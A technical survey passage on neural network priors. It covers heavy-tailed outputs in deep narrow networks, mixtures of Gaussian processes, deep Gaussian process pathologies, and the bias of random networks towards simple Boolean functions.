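where K is the modified Bessel function of the second kind. Setting κ = 1/√m gives variance 1. With two hidden units, the formula reduces to e^(−|f|/κ)/(2κ), the Laplace density, which has exponential tails on both sides of a sharp peak. For any even m, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan identify the output as a sum of m/2 independent Laplace variables, so a network with 100 hidden units adds up fifty of them. Each has exponential tails, but the central limit theorem makes the bulk of their sum nearly Gaussian.

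For ReLU networks, the density is a mixture over the number of active units in each layer. Every pre-activation is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the others and of their sizes. If kᵢ units are active in hidden layer i, the network acts on this input as a linear network with hidden widths k₁, …, k_{L−1}. Writing p_lin for the linear density with the same κ, the ReLU density is

q₀ δ(f) + 2^(−m(L−1)) Σ C(m, k₁)⋯C(m, k_{L−1}) p_lin(f; k₁, …, k_{L−1}).

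The sum runs over every kᵢ from 1 to m, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m units. The term δ(f) is a point mass at zero, which arises when all units in some hidden layer are inactive and the network outputs exactly zero. Its probability is

q₀ = 1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^(L−1).

The smallest network with all three kinds of outcome has one hidden layer of two units. With He scaling, κ is 1. With probability 1/4 neither unit is active and the output is zero. With probability 1/2 one unit is active and the output has density K₀(|f|)/π, the Bessel density of a product of two normals. With probability 1/4 both are active and the output has density e^(−|f|)/2. The variances in the three cases are 0, 1 and 2, and their average weighted by probability is 1. The fourth moments are 0, 9 and 24, and their weighted average is 10.5, which matches the kurtosis formula.

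The point mass at zero is negligible at ordinary widths, with a probability of about 4 × 10^(−29) at m = 100 and L = 51. It can dominate in very narrow networks. At m = 5, the output is exactly zero with probability 27% at L = 11 and 80% at L = 51.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan compared the formulas with 100 million random networks at each of depths 2, 3 and 4 and found perfect agreement. The ReLU sum becomes unwieldy in larger networks, since m = 100 and L = 11 give 10²⁰ terms, though many coincide. Simulating the product of random variances is much easier. The derivations rely on rotational symmetry, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan did not see how best to extend them to biases or to the joint distribution at several inputs.

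### Depth and width growing together

A simpler description is available when both depth and width are large. The logarithm of the output's variance is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian. Its variance is about V = 5(L − 1)/m and its mean is about −V/2. The output is therefore approximately

f ≈ e^(G/2) Z, with G normal with mean −V/2 and variance V,

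where G and Z are independent. A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian is called log-normal, so the output is a Gaussian variable times an independent log-normal one.

Noci and colleagues studied this limit with depth L = γm, for constant γ, so that V tends to 5γ. They proved that the 2k-th moment of the output tends to (2k − 1)!! e^(5γk(k−1)/2), the same as for the normal log-normal mixture, where (2k − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 1. The case k = 2 gives a kurtosis of 3e^(5γ). If the depth grows more slowly than the width, the limit is an ordinary Gaussian, and if it grows faster, every even moment above the second diverges.

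The next table shows how the mixture affects individual outputs. The kurtosis values are exact, and the other columns come from the log-normal approximation with V = 5(L − 1)/m.

| Network | Kurtosis | \|f\| below 0.1 | \|f\| above 3 | \|f\| above 6, per million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian limit | 3 | 8.0% | 0.27% | 0.002 |
| m = 1,000, L = 51 | 3.85 | 8.7% | 0.7% | 20 |
| m = 100, L = 11 | 4.89 | 9.6% | 1.1% | 140 |
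| m = 100, L = 51 | 34.4 | 19% | 1.9% | 2,600 |

All four distributions have variance 1. In the last network, half of all weight draws give the output a variance below 0.29, and the output exceeds 1 in absolute value 16% of the time, compared with 32% for a Gaussian. Depth moves probability from moderate values towards zero and into the far tail.

Noci and colleagues suggest that a modeller who wants heavy tails should choose a network deeper than it is wide. A serious side effect is that the prior also concentrates near zero. At γ = 1 the limiting kurtosis is 445, but the typical variance is only e^(−2.5), or about 0.08.

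They tested the mixture at width 100 while increasing the depth from 1 to 50, drawing 10,000 networks from the prior. As depth increased, the output distribution moved away from the Gaussian but still matched the mixture very closely. A sample of that size estimates the distribution function to within about one percentage point, so the test supports the approximation for typical outputs but provides little evidence about events rarer than one in several thousand.

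### Why convergence of moments is not enough

Noci and colleagues point out that their theorem does not establish convergence in distribution. Matching moments are enough if no other distribution has the same moments as the limit, as with the Gaussian. They knew of no result that settled whether this is true of the normal log-normal mixture.

The moments alone cannot identify the limit, because the mixture shares its moments with other distributions. Let g be the density of the mixture's random variance e^G. Multiplying g by 1 + ½ sin(2π(log s + V/2)/V), where s is the value of the variance, gives a different density with the same whole-number moments. Using this density for the random variance changes the output's distribution but none of its moments.

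The central limit theorem for the logarithms avoids this problem. Hanin and Nica (2018) had already proved it in a more general setting in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*. They show that when a product of random matrices is applied to a fixed vector, the logarithm of the resulting vector's squared length approaches a Gaussian as the number and size of the matrices grow together. The largest gap between the two distribution functions is at most of order (L/m²)^(1/5), which tends to zero when L = γm.

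Hanin and Nica state the result for the Jacobian of a ReLU network, the matrix of derivatives of the network's signals with respect to its inputs. The result extends to the output because a ReLU network without biases is linear along each ray from the origin, so multiplying an input by the Jacobian at that input gives the signals. Given the last hidden layer's signals, the output is Gaussian with variance proportional to their squared length.

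Hanin and Nica compute moments by expanding the squared length as a sum over paths through the network, which gives another explanation of the number 5. For the second moment, they follow two paths, each visiting one randomly chosen unit per layer. In each layer, the paths meet with probability 1/m. A layer where they meet contributes a factor of 6 instead of 1, so the average factor is 1 + 5/m. In a linear network, a meeting contributes 3, and the average is 1 + 2/m.

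The theorem also covers many non-Gaussian weight priors. If the weights are symmetric about zero, have finite moments and take no single value with positive probability, only their variance and fourth moment affect the limit. The fourth moment matters only in the first layer, and its effect vanishes as the width grows. The heavy tails therefore come from multiplying many random layers and would appear with uniform weights too.

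The result depends on how depth and width go to infinity. If width goes to infinity first, the output is Gaussian at every depth. If depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the logarithm of the output's variance given the earlier layers' weights drifts towards minus infinity, and the output tends to zero, although its overall variance is 1 at every finite depth. The logarithm keeps a finite, non-zero spread only when depth and width grow in proportion. The ratio of a practical network's depth to its width determines which description fits it.

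If a network has several outputs, they all share the same random variance. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2021) describes the limit as a log-normal scalar times a vector of independent Gaussians, mainly for residual networks but with the fully connected network as a special case. Two outputs at the same input are therefore uncorrelated but not independent. At m = 100 and L = 51, the correlation of their squares is 0.31.

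### What expansions in the depth-to-width ratio miss

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's book treats a finite network as a Gaussian process plus corrections, with L/m as the expansion parameter. This works if the ratio is small. To first order, the correction for a single output with variance 1 is Nica and Ortmann's with κ = 15(L − 1)/m, which multiplies the Gaussian density by

1 + (5/8)((L − 1)/m)(f⁴ − 6f² + 3).

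Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan obtain an expansion of this form from the exact densities and note that it reproduces earlier finite-width corrections. Their coefficient for linear networks is 1/4, which agrees with the kurtosis formula. For ReLU networks they give 5/4, but the kurtosis formula implies 5/8.

The first-order density becomes negative at f = √3 when (L − 1)/m exceeds about 0.27, because the polynomial f⁴ − 6f² + 3 has its minimum of −6 there. A network with m = 100 and L = 51 has a ratio of 0.5, and using the exact kurtosis in the correction does not fix this at that ratio.

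At smaller ratios, the main error is in the tails. Every finite order of the expansion is a Gaussian density times a polynomial, and e^(−f²/2) shrinks faster than any polynomial grows at large f. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan therefore call the heavy tails an essentially non-perturbative effect, meaning that no finite number of correction terms reproduces them. At m = 100 and L = 11, the corrected density with the exact kurtosis gives an output beyond six standard deviations a probability of about 2 in 10 million, while the log-normal approximation gives 1,400 in 10 million.

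The log-normal approximation errs in the opposite direction, but much further out in the tail. The mixture's tail is heavier than that of any sub-Weibull distribution, whereas the tail of a finite-depth network is sub-Weibull with parameter L/2. At m = 100 and L = 51, the mixture overstates the fourth moment by 6% and the eighth by a factor of about 2.5. Correspondingly, Hanin and Nica's estimate of the 2k-th moment requires k(k − 1)/2 to be smaller than the width.

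The first-order correction is enough for estimating the typical size of the outputs of a wide, fairly shallow network. If the ratio of depth to width is around 0.1 or more, or if the answer depends on outputs of several standard deviations, the log-normal mixture is safer and hardly more difficult to compute. For still rarer outputs, one can work directly with the product of random variances, which is exact.

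*Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026) extends the joint limit from one input to many. It covers the random covariance matrix of many inputs in a deep linear network, which is governed by the depth-to-width ratio multiplied by the number of inputs.

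## Narrow deep networks: random covariances and lost input directions

The heavy tails at a single input come from a random variance. At several inputs, the covariance is random too. In a network without biases whose output weights have variance ω²/m, fixing the signals in the last hidden layer gives the outputs at inputs x and x′ the covariance

K̂(x, x′) = (ω²/m) [h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + hₘ(x)hₘ(x′)],

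where hⱼ(x) is the signal of hidden unit j. The random weights of the earlier layers determine this kernel, so the function prior of a finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each draw of those weights.

### A kernel that varies between draws

Pleiss and Cunningham proved in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) that such a mixture is a Gaussian process only if the kernel is the same in almost every draw. The proof uses the characteristic function of a weighted sum of outputs, which determines the sum's distribution. For a Gaussian with variance q, this function equals e^(−q/2) at 1. The exponential function is strictly convex, so averaging e^(−q/2) over a random q gives a larger value than evaluating it at the average q, unless q is constant. By convexity, the joint density at zero and the even moments of every weighted sum are also at least as large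 as those of a Gaussian with the same covariance.

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, calculated how much the kernel varies in a deep linear network. If K is the average kernel and the width is large compared with the depth, then

Var K̂(x, x′) ≈ ((L − 1)/m) [K(x, x)K(x′, x′) + K(x, x′)²].

For two orthogonal inputs with output variance 1, the covariance has mean zero and a standard deviation of about √((L − 1)/m). At m = 100 this is 0.1 for L = 2 and 0.32 for L = 11. The kernel therefore varies more as depth increases and less as width increases. In nonlinear networks the kernel's variance still falls as 1/m, but its dependence on depth is more complicated because the average kernel changes from layer to layer.

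When the kernel is random, the prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the kernels that make the observed targets more likely. In a single Gaussian process, the targets affect the predictions but not the kernel. Pleiss and Cunningham write the posterior mean as an average of functions from many RKHSs, with weights that depend on the targets, whereas at infinite width there is only one RKHS.

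A network with one linear hidden unit and two outputs shows the difference. It computes v₁(w · x) and v₂(w · x), where w is the vector of incoming weights. Suppose noise-free data show that the first output depends only on the first input coordinate. Then w must point along that coordinate, so the second output also depends only on it, even if nobody has observed the second output. With infinitely many hidden units, the two outputs are independent, so the first gives no information about the second. Aitchison concludes that infinitely wide Bayesian networks cannot do transfer learning, in which features learned on a large data set help with a task that has little data.

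### Compositions of random functions

Deep Gaussian processes, which Damianou and Lawrence introduced in 2013, have the same layered structure. Each is a composition of n random functions, and each coordinate of each function is an independent draw from a Gaussian process. The width m is the number of coordinates that one function passes to the next. Composing kernels gives a single Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but in a deep Gaussian process the first function maps the inputs to random points, so the covariance of the second function's values at those points is also random.

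Aitchison, and Pleiss and Cunningham, point out that a finite Bayesian network is a special kind of deep Gaussian process. Given the signals from the layer below, each layer is a Gaussian process whose kernel has only as many features as there are hidden units. Deep Gaussian processes usually have kernels with infinitely many features, so they can approximate very general functions even at width 1.

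Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, kept some hidden layers, the bottlenecks, at a fixed width and let all the others grow. Each stretch between bottlenecks tends to a Gaussian process, and they proved that the whole network tends to the composition of these processes. Because a stretch receives random inputs from the bottleneck below, and these inputs change as the network widens, convergence at each fixed input is not enough. The proof also needs some uniformity over inputs.

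The squared-exponential kernel arises from such a network if the activation function is cos z + sin z. But some deep Gaussian processes are not limits of this kind. With independent, identically distributed weights, rotating all the inputs together leaves the prior unchanged, so a kernel that favours one input coordinate cannot arise. Agrawal and colleagues also proved that, in a network with a single bottleneck, widening the bottleneck restores the ordinary Gaussian process limit.

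Agrawal and colleagues find that when wide ReLU layers with biases and weight variances above He scaling follow a bottleneck, the output correlations do not all tend to 1 as the number of these layers grows. They conclude that the network keeps information about its inputs at extreme depth.

For any fixed signals in the bottleneck, the later layers still drive every correlation to 1. They preserve only differences in signal size, which the bottleneck creates at random even between inputs of the same norm. In the limit, after rescaling, a function drawn from the prior is therefore a single Gaussian random variable multiplied by a non-negative function of the input. This product never changes sign, so a classifier that thresholds it at zero puts every input in the same class.

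With He scaling and no biases, if the bottleneck is the first hidden layer and infinitely many wide layers follow, the limiting correlation between the outputs at two orthogonal inputs is 0.318 for a bottleneck of width 1 and 0.88 for one of width 10.

### The slope in one dimension

Duvenaud and colleagues studied compositions of many narrow random functions. In one dimension, with kernel σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2w²)), the slope of each function at any point is normal with mean 0 and variance s² = σ²/w². By the chain rule, the slope of the composition is the product of the slopes of its n functions. These factors are independent because the functions are independent and each has the same slope distribution everywhere.

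The logarithm of the absolute slope is thus a sum of n independent terms. Each has

mean log s − (γ + log 2)/2 ≈ log s − 0.635, and variance π²/8 ≈ 1.23,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sum has n times this mean and n times this variance, and it is approximately normal when n is large. Duvenaud and colleagues print twice this mean, which is correct for the squared slope, and let the variance of the sum grow as n² instead of n. The value above agrees with Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), who in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* give −γ − log 2 as the mean logarithm of a squared standard normal variable.

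Duvenaud and colleagues suggest s² = π/2, which keeps the mean absolute slope at 1 for any number of layers. But the mean logarithm of the absolute slope then falls by 0.409 per layer, so the typical slope, defined as the exponential of that mean, is 0.66 after one layer and 0.017 after ten. By then the absolute slope exceeds 1 only about 12% of the time, and rare steep places keep its mean at 1. No value of s keeps both the mean and the typical slope constant. Raising s to 1.89 keeps the typical slope at 1, but the mean absolute slope then grows by half with every layer and reaches 60 after ten.

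This effect of multiplying random factors also makes the scale of a network's output at one input nearly log-normal. In the ten-layer draw that Duvenaud and colleagues plot, the function is nearly flat in some regions and varies rapidly in others. Its values also cluster around a few levels, because once one layer maps two regions to the same value, later layers cannot separate them.

### When the composition becomes constant

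Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues (2017), in *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?*, proved that the composition tends to a constant function with probability 1 if s² is below 1/m. At width 1 this condition does not cover s² = π/2. Kozdoba and Mannor found the exact threshold. Functions become constant if w/σ is larger than

√2 e^(ψ(m/2)/2),

where ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. At width 1 the threshold is 0.53, which is the point where the mean logarithm of the slope is zero. The choice s² = π/2 gives w/σ = 0.80, so these functions become constant although their mean absolute slope stays at 1.

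Below the threshold, the outputs at different inputs stay apart. Kozdoba and Mannor proved that their joint distribution tends to a limit in which each output is Gaussian but no two are jointly Gaussian. They also simulated 1,000 points at width 100 and depth 1,000. With w/σ at 90% of the threshold, the points looked like a featureless Gaussian cloud, as independent outputs would. At 99% and above, they formed clusters, strings and loops that differed from draw to draw. At this width, therefore, only a very narrow range of scales gives visible structure, and most others give outputs close to a constant or to noise.

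Dunlop and colleagues remark that the collapse is unlikely when the layers are wide, which is true if the length scale w stays fixed as m grows. In a neural network, however, the weight variances are divided by the width, which corresponds here to w/σ = √m. This ratio is slightly above the threshold at every width (10 compared with 9.95 at m = 100). In the infinite-width limit, it gives the critical map c → e^(c−1) of the composed squared-exponential kernel. At finite width, Kozdoba and Mannor's formula implies that the typical squared distance between two nearby signals shrinks to about e^(−n/m) of its starting value over n layers, while the average squared distance stays almost the same. The collapse therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width.

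### Several dimensions: one direction comes to dominate

When each layer has several coordinates, the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope. Its singular values are the factors by which the function stretches or shrinks small steps in a set of perpendicular input directions. Duvenaud and colleagues proved that if each layer's kernel is a product over coordinates, as the squared-exponential kernel is, then the Jacobian of a deep Gaussian process is a product of independent matrices with independent Gaussian entries.

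They plotted the normalised singular values of five-dimensional deep Gaussian processes with two and six layers. At six layers the largest tended to be much larger than the others, so the function responded mainly to movement in one direction. In another experiment, they passed points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution through successive random functions, and by the sixth the points had gathered along thin filaments. Random finite neural networks also produced filaments, and tended to concentrate the points in small clumps because their hidden units saturated.

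A calculation with random matrices gives the rate at which the directions separate. A 5 × 5 matrix of standard normal entries multiplies the length of a vector by a random factor, the square root of a chi-squared variable with five degrees of freedom. It multiplies the area of a small parallelogram by this factor and an independent one with four degrees of freedom, a volume by a further factor with three, and so on. In a long product, the mean logarithms of these factors are the growth rates of the five singular values. Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio of the second singular value to the largest by 0.87, and the corresponding ratios for the third, fourth and fifth by 0.72, 0.53 and 0.26. Going from two layers to six multiplies the ratio for the second by about 0.57 and the ratio for the fifth by about 0.005. Because s cancels out of these ratios, no choice of kernel scale can prevent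 the separation.

Duvenaud and colleagues thought the problem unlikely to be severe in the wide, relatively shallow networks that are commonly used. They report, without a figure, that in simulations with more than 100 hidden dimensions the singular values stayed relatively flat for hundreds of layers. According to their theorem, this can be true of at most the few largest singular values. At width 100, the second singular value falls to about 60% of the largest over a hundred layers, but the fiftieth shrinks relative to the largest by a factor of about 30 every ten layers. Wide networks therefore keep several input directions for longer than narrow ones do, but far fewer than their width.

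Losing input directions matters less for a network with a single output, because any smooth function with one output has only one direction of steepest change at each point. It matters more when a network has several outputs, which all come to depend on the same local combination of inputs, or when its hidden layers have to supply features for several tasks. The loss also depends on each layer receiving input only from the layer below, and Duvenaud and colleagues avoid it by connecting the input to every layer.

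### The case for a random kernel

Pleiss and Cunningham, as well as Aitchison, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about narrow networks. They argue that the random kernel allows a Bayesian network to learn features, and that a very wide network performs worse because it has lost this ability.

Aitchison's simplest test used linear networks with one hidden layer (L = 2), ten outputs, and 20 inputs with four coordinates each. When a network with one, two or four hidden units generated the data, a model with the same number of units predicted best, as Bayesian theory implies. Aitchison then made the model wrong by changing the generating network's inputs, either multiplying them by 100 or setting all but one coordinate to zero, while the fitted network still received the original inputs. Predictions again improved up to a certain width and then got worse. In the infinite-width limit, this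 model is linear regression, so its hidden layer contributes nothing.

To separate the effect of width from that of capacity, Pleiss and Cunningham used deep Gaussian processes, which have ample capacity at any width, whereas a neural network can represent more functions as it gets wider. In one illustration, a composition of two functions at width 1 fitted a noisy step well. Its posterior covariance was low between points near the step and extended over long distances elsewhere. The infinite-width limit, whose covariance depends only on the distance between inputs, blurred the step.

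Pleiss and Cunningham's main experiment covered six regression data sets with at most 1,000 training examples each. They sampled the posteriors by Monte Carlo instead of using an approximation that needs less computation. The models with two random functions had the same prior mean and covariance at every width, so only the higher moments changed. These models generally predicted new data best at width 2, and as width increased, their predictions worsened almost steadily towards those of the limiting Gaussian process. Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer usually did best with 8 to 16 units, presumably because narrower ones could not represent the data well enough. Those with two hidden layers did best with at most 8 units per layer.

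The result for width 1 is less certain. In the supplement, Pleiss and Cunningham generated data from a deep Gaussian process of width 1 and fitted models of several widths. The width-1 model should have performed best, but it had the lowest average log likelihood (−0.836, compared with −0.760 at width 2), so the sampler had probably failed to explore that model's posterior.

They also varied the number of composed functions while holding the prior mean and covariance fixed. This is the cleanest test of whether depth helps through the higher moments alone. The table gives the average log likelihood of new data (higher is better). The case n = 1 is the limiting Gaussian process.

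| Data set | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −0.532 | −0.520 | −0.482 |
| Boston | −0.890 | −0.684 | −0.609 |
| Energy | −0.477 | −0.434 | −0.383 |
| Concrete | −0.663 | −0.573 | −0.620 |
| Power | −0.249 | −0.260 | −0.251 |
| PolTele | −0.476 | −0.381 | −0.318 |

Three functions did better than one on five of the six data sets, and on the sixth the difference was negligible. On the Boston housing data, the gain of 0.281 means the deeper model typically gave a new target about 32% more probability density. Pleiss and Cunningham chose the kernel settings that best suited the Gaussian process, so the settings did not favour the deeper models.

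Agrawal and colleagues also found a best width, using the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that a model assigns to the training targets before it is fitted to them. The best bottleneck had 8 units for the Iris flower data, 64 for Boston housing and 1,024 for an artificial problem with two interlocked rings. The last result is weak evidence for narrow layers, since a model with a bottleneck that wide is close to a Gaussian process.

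These results are compatible with the pathology because the successful models had only two or three random functions, too few for one direction to dominate completely. The best neural networks were only moderately non-Gaussian. Ignoring biases, a ReLU network with one hidden layer has an output kurtosis of 4.9 with 8 units and 3.9 with 16. The experiments support a moderately random kernel on small data sets but provide little evidence about narrow networks with dozens of layers.

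The evidence from ordinary training is harder to interpret. Pleiss and Cunningham trained networks with L = 3 on MNIST, using several fixed strengths of weight decay. With stronger weight decay, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000, but with very weak weight decay, extra width did little or no harm. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers did best at widths between about 500 and 1,000. Pleiss and Cunningham did not retune the weight decay for each width, and they acknowledge that other settings might change the result.

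Aitchison compared the kernels of a 34-layer residual network, before and after training on CIFAR-10, with those of its infinite-width counterpart. The two were highly correlated before training. Gradient descent clearly changed the features, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 at the first layer and almost zero at the last, where the network's kernel became much more like one built from the class labels.

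But the loss of a random kernel probably doesn't explain why wide trained networks did worse. In deep linear networks, Aitchison found that the posterior kernel stays close to the prior kernel when the width is much larger than the number of outputs. Training with weight decay instead searches for the peak of the posterior density, where the kernel moves towards the labels at every width. A trained network can therefore learn features even at widths where the full Bayesian posterior learns almost none.

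## Depth and the preference for simple functions

A two-class classifier uses only the sign of the network's output, so a prior on functions becomes a prior on labellings of the inputs. Under this prior, some labellings are far more probable than others, and the more probable ones tend to be simple. Adding ReLU layers strengthens this preference by most measures, but largely because a larger share of random networks assign every input to the same class. Adding layers to chaotic tanh networks weakens the preference for simple labellings.

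### Four measures of simplicity

Most of the experiments use Boolean functions, which take n bits as input and return one bit. A truth table, which lists the output for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, describes such a function completely. With n = 7 the table has 128 entries, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

The first measure is how far the truth table can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute this in general, so *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) mainly uses Lempel–Ziv complexity. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm splits the string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. For a 128-bit table, the complexity is 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the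 table forwards and backwards, and constant functions get the value 7.

The share of inputs in one class is a cruder measure of simplicity. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) convert the share p of inputs labelled 1 into the entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

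A function's frequency content comes from writing it as a weighted sum of parities. The parity of k chosen bits is +1 if an even number of them are 1 and −1 otherwise, and its frequency is k. If the labels are also +1 and −1, the average frequency, weighted by the squared coefficients, equals the number of single-bit flips that change the label, averaged over inputs. One can also count the fewest bit flips needed to change an input's label.

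| Function of seven bits | Lempel–Ziv complexity | Share of 1s | Average frequency | Flips to the nearest other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | none exists |
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 17.5 | 0.8% | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Copy of the first bit | 21 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 91 | 50% | 7 | 1 |
| Typical random function | near the maximum | about 50% | about 3.5 | about 1 |

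The measures disagree about the function that copies the first input bit, which is simple by compression and frequency but about as complex as a random function by the other two. All four rank the constant functions as simplest. A rise in average simplicity may therefore mean only that constant functions have become more common.

### Sampling random functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a ReLU network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units (L = 3), after checking that it could express almost all Boolean functions of seven bits. They repeatedly drew random weights, recorded the network's outputs on all 128 inputs as a truth table, and counted how often each table came up. Their largest sample had 10¹⁰ draws. If every function were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

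Instead, some functions came up very often. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. The constant 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the formula has no adjustable parameters. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities vary over 39 orders of magnitude. But 10¹⁰ draws can show only about ten of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

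In a sample of 10⁸ draws of uniformly distributed weights, the highest probability of any function at each level of Lempel–Ziv complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, and all the common functions had low complexity. Smaller samples with Gaussian weights gave similar results.

The same researchers drew a million sets of Gaussian weights at each depth L = 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. Complex functions became more common from L = 1 to L = 3, most likely because the shallowest networks cannot express many of them. From L = 3 on, the distribution shifted towards lower complexity.

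Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network half as wide, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on target functions with exactly 64 ones, which makes the two classes equal. The network made more errors on targets that were harder to compress, so the preference at L = 3 is not just for unequal classes.

### The bound from information theory

The experiment tested a prediction from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe an object. Suppose a short program describes the architecture and the weight prior. It can then compute the probability of every function and assign shorter code words to more probable ones. A function f with probability P(f) needs a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is at most that length plus a constant for the program. Rearranging gives

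P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+b).

A probable function must have a short description. The practical version of this bound replaces the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) with aK̃(f) + b, where K̃ is a computable estimate such as Lempel–Ziv complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network.

The bound does not set a minimum probability for simple functions. Even a prior that makes all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely satisfies it, since no truth table needs a description much longer than 128 bits. Mingard and colleagues add that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only large values of it, so there is no full explanation of why computable estimates work on small systems. They also point out that the bound depends only weakly on the network. It is therefore of little use for studying the effect of depth.

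*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines simple but improbable outputs and concludes that such outputs somewhat weaken the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses.

### Class balance

Mingard and colleagues studied networks with a single layer of weights and no bias, whose inputs are n-digit strings of 0s and 1s. They proved that if the weight prior is symmetric about zero in each coordinate, the number of inputs labelled 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

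The case of two input bits shows why. Suppose the first weight is larger in absolute value than the second. If both weights are positive, the network labels three inputs 1. If only the first is positive, it labels two, if only the second is positive, it labels one, and if both are negative, it labels none. The four sign patterns are equally likely and give four different counts, so each count is equally likely. The proof shows that this holds for any n.

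Far fewer functions produce a very unequal split between 0s and 1s than an even split, so each function with a very unequal split is more probable on average. With seven bits, the all-0 function has probability 1/128. Only seven functions that this network can express have a single 1, and their combined probability is also 1/128.

Adding linear layers of any width leaves the distribution of counts unchanged. For ReLU layers, Mingard and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks without biases, each added layer lowers the average entropy for any set of inputs, unless their correlations are all already 1. With biases, the result holds if the bias variance is large enough or the network is already deep enough.

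The correlation map explains the direction of the effect, because each ReLU layer raises the correlation c between the outputs for two inputs. Two jointly Gaussian outputs with correlation c have opposite signs with probability arccos(c)/π, so a higher c makes different labels less likely. For orthogonal inputs, the probability of different labels falls from 50% at L = 1 to 40% at L = 2, 26% at L = 5, 16% at L = 11 and 3% at L = 101.

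In simulations with seven-bit inputs and hidden layers of 64 units, the probability of the all-0 function rose towards 1/2 as depth increased. The shallowest network is an exception if the bits are coded as −1 and 1, because a single layer without a bias gives opposite inputs opposite labels, so the two classes are always exactly equal in size. Adding ReLU layers removes this symmetry.

### Distance to the other class

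De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, measured simplicity by how many bits one must flip to change the label. For wide ReLU networks and long inputs coded as −1 and 1, they proved that the nearest input with the other label is on average at least

√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away. This is about 4.8 flips for n = 1,000, compared with one for a uniformly random function. If one flips randomly chosen bits in turn, the number needed to change the label grows in proportion to n. Simulations at L = 3 put it at about n/3, compared with two flips for a random function.

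In a heuristic argument from the same paper, depth enters through S, the slope at cosine 1 of the kernel as a function of the cosine between inputs. If the output is scaled to variance 1, flipping one of the n input bits changes it by a Gaussian amount with variance of about 4S/n. If successive changes are roughly independent, their total variance reaches 1 after n/(4S) flips, which is enough to reverse a typical output. The distance to the nearest input with a different label is proportional to 1/√S.

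For ReLU without biases, S is 1 at every depth, so depth doesn't affect these estimates as long as n is large enough. With n = 1,000, the kernel follows this slope over the relevant distance only if L is well below about 70. In deeper networks, the outputs become more alike than the estimate assumes, and many networks give every input the same label.

For chaotic tanh networks, S grows exponentially with depth. With signals of size 1 and no biases, S is about 27 at L = 21. The predicted distance for n = 1,000 is then less than one flip, so the formula no longer applies and an input typically has a neighbour with the other label.

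De Palma and colleagues point out that parity has low Kolmogorov complexity but is exponentially improbable under the prior, because flipping any input bit changes its label. The same reasoning applies to a function that copies one bit out of a thousand, since every input is one flip from the other class. The prior therefore favours functions that are insensitive to small input changes, which is a narrower property than having a short description.

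### The best depth for each frequency

In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) asked whether depth always helps a network learn more complex features. They studied the kernels' eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly over all bit strings and showed that, in high dimensions, these agree with the eigenvalues for Gaussian inputs or inputs on a sphere.

For wide ReLU networks with He scaling and many input bits, the kernel recursion gives the share of output variance at each frequency k. This share is the coefficient of the k-th power when the output correlation is expanded as a power series in the cosine between the inputs.

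| Frequency | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 31.8% | 49.4% | 60.5% | 68.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50.0% | 30.2% | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

Each frequency's share is largest at a particular depth: L = 1 for frequency 1, L = 2 for frequency 2, L = 4 for frequency 3 and L = 5 for frequency 4. More complex targets therefore suit deeper networks up to a point, though the differences near the best depth are small. A larger prior share doesn't guarantee better predictions, because these also depend on the noise variance and the other frequencies in the target.

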